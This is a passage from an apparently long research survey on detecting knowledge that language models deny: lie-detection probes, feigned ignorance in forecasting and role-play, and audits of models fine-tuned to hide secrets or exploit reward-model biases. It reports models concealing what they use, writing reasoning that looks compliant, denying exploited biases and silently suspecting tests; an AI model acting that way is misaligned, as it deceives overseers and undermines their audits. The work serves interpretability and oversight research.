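They would need matching versions for chakras, and would use all three studies' probes to take readings from both the user's and the assistant's turns. If the aether readings reversed only after Darwin had defended the aether in conversation, and every probe showed the reversal, the reconciliation would be right. A reversal with only one probe would suggest that the probe's training was the cause. If the chakra readings reversed and the aether readings did not, the topic would be the more likely cause. von Klinski and colleagues suggest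 studying long conversations in future work.

### Truth directions in other contexts

Contexts other than role-play also change these readings. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that probes often responded even to sentences that were irrelevant to whether a statement was true.

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how far the direction itself turns. For each statement, they subtracted the activations behind a false response from those behind a true one. They did this with and without a relevant passage in the prompt, giving two vectors, **v**₁ and **v**₂. The angle between them is

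θ = arccos( **v**₁ · **v**₂ / (|**v**₁| |**v**₂|) ),

where 0° means that the direction is unchanged and 90° that the two directions have nothing in common. In four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters, the angle was close to 90° in the early layers and fell sharply towards the middle ones, but it never reached zero. It was consistently larger when the passage contradicted what the model had learned than when it agreed. A probe fitted without context may therefore be least reliable when the context disagrees with the network's stored information, and many roles create just this situation.

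A network may still represent the truth when a probe fails in a new context. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B for five kinds of truth, including empirical facts, logic and facts within fiction. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds. But the probes did little better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, when the prompt told the model to play a dishonest person or when the model had changed its answer to please the user. A single probe trained on all the kinds did well on all of them.

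Perhaps a probe trained on enough conversations could likewise find the true answers about chakras after the assistant has declared itself a god. But that wouldn't show that the network uses the signal. When Ying and colleagues pushed the activations along a direction that worked for every kind of truth, the model's preference for correct answers fell slightly, while directions specific to one kind raised it.

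### Is a model that plays a liar deceiving anyone?

Researchers who build lie detectors need examples of models lying, and the easiest way to get them is to give a model a role with a reason to lie. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that these are the right examples. They want to detect strategic deception, a systematic attempt to make someone believe something false to bring about some outcome. A model playing a role may instead be like an actor playing a liar, who says false things without trying to fool the audience.

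One of Smith and colleagues' examples comes from MASK, an honesty benchmark. The model plays a secret agent guarding documents under the White House. The President asks whether there has been a breach, and the agent has a reason to hide it. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a scene in which the agent snaps to attention with "adrenaline coursing through my veins" and assures the President that everything is secure. This counts as dishonest under MASK, but it looks like fiction. When asked who would write such prompts, Gemini very often guessed an AI safety researcher. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the question itself may have raised this suspicion, but Gemini had written the stage directions before anyone asked.

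They also found that "You can stop roleplaying now" almost always ended the MASK roles, but when a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it was very difficult to get Gemini to say otherwise. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. Smith and colleagues think that telling Gemini it was Qwen, without "pretend", changed the model's belief about its identity, in which case its answers were mistaken and not deceptive. Their evidence shows a change in what the character believes, but does not show that the network had lost the information that it was Gemini.

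Developers could instead look for known falsehoods, whatever the motive. Von Klinski and colleagues did this because users receive the same wrong information whether the model is acting or deceiving them. Smith and colleagues argue that this approach makes examples easier to find but does not settle whether a model keeps its original belief while playing a role, or whether fiction should count as false.

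Role-played lies are therefore a good test of whether activations retain a fact that the character denies, since the speaker's motive hardly matters to that question. But a detector's success on these lies doesn't show that it would catch a model trying to mislead its developers.

A role can also give a detector a shortcut. *Rift* (2026), a study of a small Qwen model, reports that a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But every lie came from a prompt that began "Let's play a fiction game", while the honest prompts were short, direct questions. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the game prompt rather than lying.

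### Lies about knowledge are the hardest to detect

Liars' Bench, which Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025, tests lie detectors on several kinds of lie. It contains 72,863 lies and honest answers that four open models produced. An answer counts as a lie if it contradicts the answer the model consistently gives when it has no reason to lie.

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) ran probes on four of its seven datasets, using Mistral Small 3.1 24B. The table gives AUROCs for an ordinary probe trained on other lies and for a probe trained on half of each dataset and tested on the other half. Both probes used activations from about two-thirds of the way through the network.

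| What the model lies about | Trained on other lies | Trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Itself, for example whether it is human | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous question | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The ordinary probe's score of 0.13 means that it nearly always rated an honest answer as more deceptive than a false denial of knowledge. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the version of this dataset for Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge. Checking only whether a reply denied knowledge, without using the activations, gave an AUROC of 0.916. Since that is close to 0.95, the 0.95 may not show that the activations contain a usable signal.

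Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared 78 false denials with 112 honest ones. Every denial read "I do not know the answer," so they looked for a difference inside the network. They took 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as ones about unrecorded details of real places. They placed the same denial after every question and used the average difference in activations between the two sets as a "knowledge direction".

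This direction separated false denials from honest ones in two of the four models, and narrowly in a third. The two sets of questions also differed in topic and form, so the direction may partly reflect those differences. The researchers built other directions from honest and deceptive role-play. Those mostly followed the wording of a reply, and on Llama they did no better than random directions when the wording was the same.

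To limit false alarms, the researchers set thresholds that flagged 1% of the honest answers in each dataset. At those thresholds, none of the six detectors they compared caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

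## Forecasters told to forget recent events

A model's performance on a task can show that it knows something it denies knowing, even if a lie detector misses the false denial. The clearest examples come from research on forecasting. Researchers can test how well a model predicts events by asking it about the future and waiting, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that this can take months or years. Researchers therefore often use backtesting, in which they ask about events that have already happened and score the answers at once. But the model may have learned the outcomes in training, so a model that seems to predict the 2024 US presidential election may simply remember the result.

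Questions settled after a model's training ended avoid this problem, but each new generation of models has a later cutoff, which leaves fewer such questions. Models trained only on old text can't know what came later, but Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found in *Chronologic* that they can't compete with commercial models at writing free-form answers. Some researchers have tried the easier method of telling a current model to answer as if it knew nothing after a given date.

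That instruction requires the model to feign ignorance, and dates make the result unusually easy to check. The training data probably includes the answers to questions settled before its cutoff, and it can't include the answers to later ones. If feigned ignorance worked as well as real ignorance, the model would do equally well on both sets of questions.

### Measuring the gap

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, made this comparison with nine models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They used about 470 yes-or-no questions from tournaments on Metaculus, a forecasting site. About 200 had been settled before the earliest of the nine models' cutoffs, and the rest after the latest. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, which was earlier than any of the outcomes.

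They scored each forecast with the Brier score,

*B* = (*p* − *y*)²,

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to "yes", and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, gave a probability of 1.00 that a new country would join NATO in 2023. Finland did, so the score was (1 − 1)² = 0. It gave 0.67 to a country signing the Artemis Accords, an agreement on space exploration, in June 2025. None did, so the score was (0.67 − 0)² ≈ 0.45.

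Without the instruction, the models did much better on the older questions. Adding it made their forecasts on those questions worse, as it should have, but closed only 48% of the gap between their performance without the instruction and the performance expected from real ignorance.

The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that the model encodes elections and wars more deeply because they get heavy news coverage, which makes them harder to suppress.

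### Reasoning that looks ignorant

The researchers also had the models write out their reasoning before each forecast. GPT-4o checked the reasoning for anything a person could have known only after the pretended cutoff, and human annotators agreed with it on 94% of a small sample. It found no such knowledge in about 98% of the passages, but the forecasts still benefited from later knowledge.

Gemini's perfect NATO forecast was one of the obvious violations, since its reasoning listed the countries that had ratified the new membership. A question about a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024 is harder to judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that such ceasefires are rare and suggested starting from 10–20%, then forecast 4%. A careful human forecaster could have written the same thing in good faith. Only the average over many questions can show that the outcomes influenced forecasts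 like this one. The audit could also have missed subtler signs, such as a past-tense verb for an event still to come.

Even a slight influence can improve a score a great deal. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe the influence of a remembered outcome as a pull on the forecast:

*p* = (1 − *w*) × honest forecast + *w* × outcome,

where *w* runs from 0 (no influence) to 1 (the model just repeats the outcome). Suppose that a model would honestly give an event a 40% chance, and the event happened. The honest Brier score is (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. With *w* at one half, the forecast rises to 70% and the score falls to 0.09. Half the pull has removed three-quarters of the error. The formula is an assumption about how memory affects forecasts, but it shows how a model could gain a lot from an outcome without its forecast looking suspicious.

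Models trained to reason at length had larger gaps than the others. When all the models wrote out their reasoning, the gap averaged 0.097 for the three reasoning models and 0.067 for the other six. Li and colleagues suspect that training rewards reasoning models both for following instructions and for being right, so the models learn to write arguments that appear to follow the instructions but support answers they remember. The researchers did not test this explanation, and the two groups of models also differ in size, maker and cutoff.

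### Were the later questions harder?

People's forecasts suggest that harder later questions do not explain the gap. Metaculus users, judged on the predictions they made in the first two weeks of each question, scored 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones, a difference of 0.011 that is far smaller than the models' gaps. Inaccurate stated cutoffs can't explain the result either. Paleka and colleagues warn that models sometimes know of events after their official cutoff, but this would help them on the newer questions and make the gap smaller.

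Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions, all settled in the last three months of 2024. GPT-5.1's training data ended in September 2024, so it could not have seen the answers. DeepSeek-V3.2's data ran to about the end of the year (the paper gives its cutoff as both December 2024 and January 2025). DeepSeek did better, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204. On questions whose answers neither model could have seen, GPT-5.1 scored 0.21 and DeepSeek scored 0.23, so DeepSeek was not the better forecaster in general.

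DeepSeek did 0.094 better on the late-2024 questions than on those that neither model had seen, while GPT-5.1 did only 0.006 better. The difference, 0.088, is an estimate of how much the later training data helped DeepSeek on the late-2024 questions, whose answers it had probably seen.

The comparison still doesn't show that DeepSeek had memorized the outcomes. Its training data also included several more months of ordinary news, which would help anyone predict events that autumn. Asking both models the same questions at the same distance from the outcome doesn't make their background knowledge equal, though Li and colleagues say it controls for this difference. The models are also different networks from different companies, and one may be better at following the instruction to forget.

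Zhang and Stadie show that background knowledge can be a serious problem for comparisons of this kind. They scored five leading models only on questions settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on earlier questions than on later ones, by 0.044 to 0.061. Their background knowledge was a better guide to the world just after training than to the world a year later. Zhang and Stadie prove that this advantage can't be distinguished from memorised answers using forecasts and outcomes alone.

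They recommend looking for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff, since background knowledge should go out of date gradually, or comparing the model with a similar one that can't have seen the answers. With these stricter methods, they found no significant effect of memorised answers, at the cutoffs they tested, in five models that a simple before-and-after comparison would have flagged. Li and colleagues report jumps of about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek, each at the model's own cutoff. But they plotted the scores by quarter, which makes it hard to tell a sudden jump from a steep rise over a few months.

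Whether a model remembered an outcome or only knew the background is crucial for judging its skill as a forecaster, but matters less for judging how well it feigns ignorance. The models had been told to forget everything after January 2023, so if DeepSeek used news from autumn 2024, it used knowledge its character was not supposed to have, even if that news did not include the answer.

Another way to avoid comparing questions of unequal difficulty is to keep the question the same and change only the date. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, told models to use no knowledge after May 2002. They then told them it was May 2005, gave the current US interest rate, growth and inflation, and asked for the interest rate a year later. In a second version, they gave the same figures but moved the date to long after the model's release. A model that really ignored everything after 2002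 should give similar forecasts in both cases, but none of the models they tested did. Kimi K2, which wrote that it had relied only on information up to 2002, forecast a rate of 5.0% for May 2006, the actual rate that month. One correct forecast proves little, and a forecaster with no knowledge after 2002 might reasonably be less sure about a date decades away.

### What an instruction can suppress

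Telling a model to forget works better on some kinds of knowledge than on others. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) told models that their memory ended on 31 December of a certain year, then asked three kinds of question. The table gives average success rates for DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o.

| What the model should ignore | Example | Success |
|---|---|---|
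| A fact that the question asks for | Who is the US president, as of 2022? | 82.5% |
| A new word or meaning | What does "TikTok" mean, as of about 2010? | 70.0% |
| An event that affects the answer | In which year are the Tokyo Olympics, as of 2018? | 19.2% |

The Olympics question doesn't mention the pandemic that delayed the Games from 2020 to 2021. To answer as someone in 2018 would, the model has to realise that its usual answer depends on a later event, then work out what people would have expected without it. The models rarely did this, which fits the forecasting results, in which models avoided mentioning later events but still gave answers that depended on them.

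The success rates for words may be too high, because Gao and colleagues counted a definition as a success if the instruction moved it even slightly closer to the old meaning.

Reasoning models did much better on the indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70–72% of them and OpenAI's o3 on 48–53%, depending on the wording of the instruction, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o succeeded on 13–20%. This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues, who found that reasoning models were worse at simulating ignorance, but the tasks were different. Gao and colleagues offered two answers, one from before the change and one from after it. A model that remembers the postponement can look ignorant by using that memory to rule out 2021 and choose 2020. A forecast of an uncertain event has no such ready-made answer, and even a small shift towards the actual outcome improves its score. This explanation is an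 inference that neither study tested.

### Characters who know too much for their date

Models have the same problem when they play fictional or historical characters. In 2024 Ahn, Lee and colleagues published *TimeChara*, a set of 10,895 test items about 14 characters from series such as *Harry Potter* and *The Hunger Games*. Each item places a character at one moment in the story. Harry in his first year at school should not be able to answer "Who is your wife?", but models of the time, including GPT-4o, often revealed later events. In the paper's main illustration, a fifth-year Harry mentions his marriage to Ginny Weasley.

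In *Concept Incongruence*, Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025) had models play 100 historical figures and asked them about US presidents, including some who took office after the figures had died. When asked about the period after the character's death, Llama 3.1 8B declined or claimed ignorance in 18.7% of its replies but gave an answer in 93.8%, so many replies did both. As Marie Curie, who died in 1934, it said it didn't know who the 46th president was, then added, "Let me ask my husband. Oh, he told me it's Joe Biden."

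The second half of that reply makes the first half worthless as evidence about the network. But the reply doesn't show a failed attempt by Llama to suppress the name. The prompt included instructions to play the role and output only the answer, but none to end the character's knowledge at death. A probe on Llama's activations detected whether a figure was dead with nearly 100% accuracy when the model was asked about that person, but only about 85% when it was playing the person. Some of these characters may have answered because nothing in the role clearly marked them as dead.

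Newer models can separate a denial from an answer more clearly. In *CHARM*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) asked models playing 20 historical characters about modern people, fictional characters and inventions. A model playing Shakespeare says he does not know Beth Harmon, the chess prodigy from *The Queen's Gambit*. In a separate conversation, still playing Shakespeare, it answers a multiple-choice question about who taught her chess. One of the five options is "I cannot answer that question", but the model correctly chooses Mr. Shaibel, the orphanage's custodian.

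When GPT-5.5 denied knowing the person or character, it still answered the question 87.8% of the time. Of these 643 answers, 519 were correct, whereas guessing among the four real answers would have produced about 160. Han and colleagues then asked GPT-5.5 each of the 519 questions while it played the character the question was about. As Beth Harmon, for example, it had to say who taught her chess. It answered 98.3% correctly in these roles and 95.6% with no role. The denials were therefore almost no evidence that the network lacked the facts.

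For modern concepts such as smartphones, GPT-5.5 denied knowledge and then answered in only 4.5% of cases. Han and colleagues think that facts about particular people are harder to suppress. The wording may also matter. "What do you usually do when your smartphone battery dies?" addresses Shakespeare directly, while the question about Beth Harmon is ordinary trivia. The prompt also told models to select "the correct answer" and to choose what the character would say, which may have led some to answer.

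The order of the questions also made a large difference. When GPT-4o answered the multiple-choice questions about people and characters in separate conversations, it chose "I cannot answer" 10.4% of the time. When it had already been asked in the same conversation whether the character knew the person, the rate rose to 80.6%. The earlier denial seems to have made the model's later answers more consistent with it. An examiner who wants to know what the network encodes should therefore ask whether the character knows the person in one conversation and set the task in another.

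### Using performance to test a denial

A task-performance test can undermine a model's denial that it knows a fact only if knowing the fact affects performance and the examiner can estimate how well the model would do without it. The late-2024 questions met both conditions because GPT-5.1 could not have known the answers.

The test must also prevent the model from succeeding in some other way. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question from 2021: will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100? A model that realises it is being tested in 2025 can rule out "yes" without knowing that she died in 2022. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if she were still alive, nobody could have scored the question yet.

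A model's apparent failure to use a fact means little unless the examiner has first established that the network has learned it. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) makes this a condition of its tests, since a model can easily follow an instruction to forget something it never learned. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes a simple check for knowledge of share prices. The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B only the name and ticker of the camera company Kodak and the date 29 July 2020, when Kodak's shares soared after news of a government loan. The model assigned a probability of about 99.99% to the price having gone up.

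A character's answers can reveal what the model knows even when the task has no right answer. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied models that play customers in simulated surveys. The researchers told each character that it had never heard of an obscure product, ingredient or organisation, such as psyllium husk, a fibre supplement. In 96 questions to each of two models, the characters never claimed to know the item. The researchers then had characters rate real items and invented ones with similar names, such as "Psyllyer humb", on a scale from 1 to 7. Across five models, real items with a good reputation scored 0.32 points higher on average than their invented counterparts.

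The effect depended on what the network knew about the item. Household chemicals with a bad safety record scored 0.57 points lower than their twins with invented names when the question was about their hazards. A general preference for real-sounding names could not explain both results. But the invented names were not perfect matches, and Lee and colleagues had no ratings from people who hadn't heard of the items. Unlike "humb", "husk" suggests a natural food to anyone who speaks English, so some of the 0.32-point difference may come from the names themselves.

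Good performance can be evidence against a model's claim not to know something, but the claim may be false even if the model's behaviour doesn't change. Ye (2026), in *Auditing Future-Memory Use in Point-in-Time Language Agents*, asked two models which of two companies would grow faster in the following year, using only documents from before a set date. DeepSeek V4 Flash had already recalled the later revenue figures in about 84% of attempts, and Qwen 3.8 27B in 49%. Ye predicted that each model would devote more of its research to the company whose figures it remembered better. Neither did, and DeepSeek devoted less to that company, perhaps because it had less reason to look for figures it already remembered.

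Anyone looking only for the predicted shift would have concluded that the models were not using the later figures, and perhaps that they did not know them. In a follow-up, Ye put one company's future revenue directly into the prompt. The models' searches still hardly changed, but their final choices moved towards that company in 17 tasks and away from it in four. The same information can therefore affect one part of a model's behaviour while hardly changing another.

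## Models trained to hide a fact they use

In the forecasting studies, researchers had to infer what a model remembered from the dates of its training data and the accuracy of its forecasts. They can avoid this guesswork by fine-tuning a model to know a particular fact, use it in its work and deny knowing it. They then ask an auditor to find the fact. Because the researchers already know it, they can measure how often each way of questioning or inspecting the model reveals it.

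### A word, an instruction and the user's gender

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to keep three kinds of secret. For the first, a guessing game, they fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on 300 conversations in which the assistant gives hints about a word such as "gold" but never says it. The word appears nowhere in the training data, so the model has to infer it from hints about alchemists and wedding rings. Another 150 examples trained the assistant to refuse when someone demands the word.

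The second model, based on Llama 3.3 70B, receives an ordinary question together with an instruction in Base64, a standard encoding that people can't easily read. The assistant follows the instruction but has learned never to reveal or decode it. For example, if the instruction is to answer as a telegram and the user asks when smartphones were first made, the assistant replies in capitals with "STOP" between the sentences.

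The third model tailors its advice to the user's gender, which the conversation doesn't mention. The version for women recommends 18 mg of iron a day, and the version for men recommends 8 mg. When asked for the user's gender, both reply that they can't determine it.

To confirm that the models had learned the secrets, and not just a habit of refusing, the researchers gave each one a task that depended on its secret. The first model could hint at any word, and a judge rated how clearly the hint pointed to the planted word. The second had to follow 20 coded instructions that were not in its training data. The third answered 400 two-choice questions whose answers depended on the user's gender. All three did far better than the original models, which were at or near chance. They did about as well as original models given the secret in their prompt, so their denials were feigned.

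### What the auditor could recover

The auditor was a small language model that was told in advance what kind of secret to look for. It had one guess at the word or the gender and five at the coded instruction. The table gives its success rates for the word and the gender. For the coded instruction, it gives a judge's rating, out of 100, of the closest of the five guesses.

| What the auditor saw | Secret word | Coded instruction | User's gender |
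|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary reply | 42% | 24 | 52% |
| An ordinary reply and the best internal reading | 85% | 49 | 85% |
| A reply to a demand for the secret | 1% | 13 | 50% |
| The same, with the best internal reading | 4% | 52 | 87% |
| The same, with a continuation of the assistant's words | 4% | 96 | 95% |
| The same, with a continuation of the user's words | 7% | 97 | 98% |

The internal readings come from activations in the middle of the network. One method, the logit lens, applies the network's final step to these activations early, to see which words they make most likely. Another finds words whose representations resemble the activations, and a third uses sparse autoencoders to list the active features. No method was best for all three secrets. Comparing activations with word representations raised the success rate to 85% for the secret word but only to 56% for gender, and a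 real auditor would not know in advance which method to trust.

In the continuation methods, the researchers wrote the opening words of an assistant or user message that was about to reveal the secret, and the network completed the message.

In the gender column, an auditor who read only the denial did no better than chance, so the denial provided almost no evidence (a likelihood ratio of about 1). What the network wrote as the user multiplied the odds of the right answer by about 42, assuming errors were equally common for men and women.

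Almost every method failed to reveal the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues attribute this to the fine-tuning, which strongly suppressed that one English word. They succeeded notably more often when they asked for the word in another language, sometimes while also adding random noise to the activations.

The internal methods found the same word 85% of the time when the model was hinting at it, but at most 4% of the time when the model was refusing to reveal it. The assistant has to represent "gold" to hint at it, but can refuse a demand without retrieving the word. Failing to find the word during a refusal is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the fact. An examiner should take the reading while the model is doing a task that requires the fact.

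An early draft of the study made the internal methods look much better at finding the secret word. In that version, the researchers trained the word and gender models only on material connected with the secrets, so the secrets affected the models' activations in general. In the final version, they mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation, and the advantage shrank. They also took the same readings from the original models. Those readings hardly helped with any secret, and they misled the auditor about the word, cutting the success rate from 42% to 30% or less.

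### Does only the assistant keep the secret?

The idea of having the network write the user's lines comes from an earlier audit, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues. They suggested that a network may reveal a secret more readily when writing the user's lines than the assistant's, because its training to conceal the secret applied mainly to the assistant character.

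The results of Cywiński and colleagues fit this hypothesis only loosely. The user's words revealed each secret one to three points more often than the assistant's. But the assistant also revealed the coded instruction and the user's gender nearly every time when the researchers wrote the start of its reply. In these models, concealment seems to depend more on how the assistant's answer begins than on who is speaking. The user character also has a separate reason to reveal the user's gender, since people know their own gender and nothing in the role calls for denying it.

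The model in the earlier audit was trained to hide more than a single word. In post-training, developers often use a reward model, a second network that scores the assistant's replies. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues invented a set of biases for such a reward model, then trained an assistant to exploit them and to deny doing so. For example, the assistant mentions the populations of countries when nobody has asked, and in German it asks the user for tips. Because the biases are fictional, no outside reviewer could know about them.

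*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) used a version of this model that other researchers had rebuilt on Llama 3.3 70B. When asked to review its own replies, the assistant never admitted to exploiting a bias.

### An honest second character

Dietz and colleagues tried to get the truth from the same network by training a second character, the "honest persona". They added an adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be switched on and off. The assistant writes its reply with the adapter off. The researchers then switch it on, and the honest persona reviews the reply and ends with a verdict of pass or fail. Because the adapter is off while the assistant is working, the honest persona can't affect what users receive.

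Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the training reviews. For each task, the model under review had answered once with a neutral system prompt and once with a prompt that encouraged some fault, such as flattery. Claude saw both answers and knew which prompt had produced each, information that an ordinary reader of the replies would not have. None of the training examples contained the fictional biases.

| Reviewer | Biased replies failed | Clean replies passed |
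|---|---|---|
| The assistant itself | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The honest persona | 96.6% | 95.3% |

Half of the replies in the test were biased, so the published accuracy of 96% is the average of the last two figures. A "fail" verdict multiplies the odds that a reply is biased by about 21. But if only one reply in a hundred were biased, five out of six "fail" verdicts would be false alarms.

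It is harder to tell how much of the 96% reflects knowledge that only this network has. Ordinary Llama had never learned about the biases but still marked almost half of the biased replies as failing, so many of them must have looked odd even to a reader who didn't know about the biases. It also had no training as a reviewer, so a fairer comparison would give it the same reviewer training and have it judge the same replies.

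Dietz and colleagues estimated the role of surface cues in a separate experiment on Gemma 3 12B. They swapped the system prompts, so that a reply written under the neutral prompt appeared under the one that encouraged the fault, and vice versa. This lowered the accuracy of Gemma's honest persona by 9.2 points. When they trained and tested a Gemma persona on replies written by another model, Qwen, the swap lowered its accuracy by 4.5 points. Gemma could have no memory of the intentions behind Qwen's replies, so the researchers attribute those 4.5 points to surface cues and the remaining 4.7 to Gemma's access to its own reasoning. The estimate is rough and doesn't apply to the 96%, which came from a different model and test.

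The written reviews are better evidence than the verdicts. One included the statement "my reward model favors responses that mention country populations parenthetically". In an empty conversation, with no reply to review, the honest persona often admitted to having biases and listed some, including the requests for tips in German. These invented rules would be hard to guess without having learned them, so such details are strong evidence that the network encoded what the assistant denied.

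The honest persona did very badly on one subject, fabricated statistics, unless its training specifically covered them. Dietz and colleagues suspect that a model exploiting a bias represents what it is doing, whereas a model that makes up a number may never represent that number as false. If so, a second character can expose feigned ignorance much more easily than confabulation.

The honest persona is still a character, and even when trained to confess, it can report behaviours that the model does not have. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) tested an adapter that other researchers had trained on many models with planted behaviours, so that it would make new models describe theirs. Across seven hidden behaviours, such as switching to French after a trigger, its rate of correct reports ranged from zero to 100%. Where the rate was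 zero, more than 95% of the time the adapter described behaviours that the model did not have. Kutsyk and Zieliński's own adapter detected all seven behaviours and made about half as many false reports, but they trained it for each model on that model's fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have.

### Turning activations into text

Other researchers have tried to avoid asking any character about itself. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a language model to take the original's activations as input and answer questions about them. The training tasks included describing a hidden system prompt and predicting the text before or after the point where the activations came from.

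They tested the oracles on the same three kinds of secret, using activations from conversations in which the assistant refused to reveal them. An oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier internal method, and scored 59 on the coded instruction, compared with 52. Having the model complete a message the researchers had started still worked much better for the coded instruction, and it requires no access to activations.

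A wrong or empty answer from an oracle is poor evidence that the model doesn't know a fact. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about 100 invented people, such as their favourite foods, then gave the oracles activations from a sentence containing only a person's name. Oracles for three open models recovered about 14% of the facts, though the models themselves gave over 80% correctly when asked directly. An oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku recovered 35%. The oracles were not trained to express uncertainty, so they usually give an answer, and it is often a wrong guess.

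An oracle learns from questions whose answers researchers already know. Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced at Anthropic, don't need such answers. One model, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a short passage of text. A second, the reconstructor, sees only that text and tries to reproduce the original activation. Training rewards the pair for a close match, which the researchers measure as

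variance explained = 1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction) / (mean squared distance of the activations from their average).

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means it is perfect. Anthropic's autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The text does not have to be true to score well. For a passage about a dynasty, the verbaliser may name a king the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that such errors usually stay close to the passage's theme, and that claims repeated over several neighbouring words are more likely to be right.

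The forum post *How robust are natural language autoencoders* quotes Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6. Judged against the text the model was reading, 64% of claims about the text's theme were plausible, compared with only 28% of claims about people or other entities and 24% of claims about details. The post also describes an experiment with a small Qwen model. Before the main training, the verbaliser normally learns from another model's guesses about what the activations contain, but the experimenters replaced these guesses with deliberately false ones. The resulting autoencoder scored 0.68, nearly as high as the normal one's 0.70, although over 99% of its claims were implausible. The normal one's share of plausible claims also fell during training, from 21% to 7.6%. Both versions usually quoted the final words of the passage correctly, and those words may have been enough to rebuild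 much of the activation.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found a similar conflict. Standard training made explanations more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also added more unsupported details. Their alternative trains the verbaliser to describe the range of activations that would fit an explanation, instead of a single one. In three model families, its explanations were as useful as those from the standard method, and confabulation grew less.

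Despite these errors, the tool helped automated auditors investigate the model with the hidden objective. In tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, auditors with an autoencoder found the cause of the model's behaviour more often than those with other tools, and sometimes did so without access to the data that had produced the behaviour. A description doesn't have to be right every time, because an auditor can treat it as a lead and check it in other ways.

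An automatic monitor that acts on its readings needs to be more reliable. In December, Lindsey (2026) argued in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations, because newer models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

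### Secrets that nobody planted

A planted secret is usually simpler than anything a model would come to hide in ordinary training. Cywiński and colleagues planted each secret in a single round of fine-tuning, and they warn that secrets that arise over long training may be spread more widely through the network and so be harder to read. Their auditor also knew whether to look for a word, an instruction or a gender, which an auditor who doesn't know whether a model is hiding anything can't be told.

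Planted secrets may be harder to uncover in one respect, because the researchers trained their models specifically to refuse direct questions about them. A model that came to conceal something as a side effect of other training might not have learned to refuse such questions, so asking directly might be enough.

In some experiments, researchers give a model information without training it to hide that information. Dietz and colleagues cite one by Yanda Chen and colleagues, who gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet hints about the answers to questions. When a hint influenced its answer, the model mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. Chinese models that avoid certain political subjects are also useful to study, because the information they withhold was not planted by the researchers studying them.

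Researchers can sometimes check a reading against the training data even when they haven't planted a fact in the model. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used these descriptions to find faulty training examples in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

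The researchers could not check their other main finding this way. During the audit before the release of Opus 4.6, the autoencoder's descriptions indicated that the model sometimes suspected it was being tested and didn't say so. No record exists of what a model suspects, so the researchers tested whether the descriptions changed as they should. Signs of suspicion were more common in test conversations than in real ones, and became less common when the researchers made the tests more realistic. This is good evidence that the descriptions track something related to suspicion, but it doesn't establish how often they are right, as a test with a planted secret would.

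## Models trained to forget, compared with models never taught

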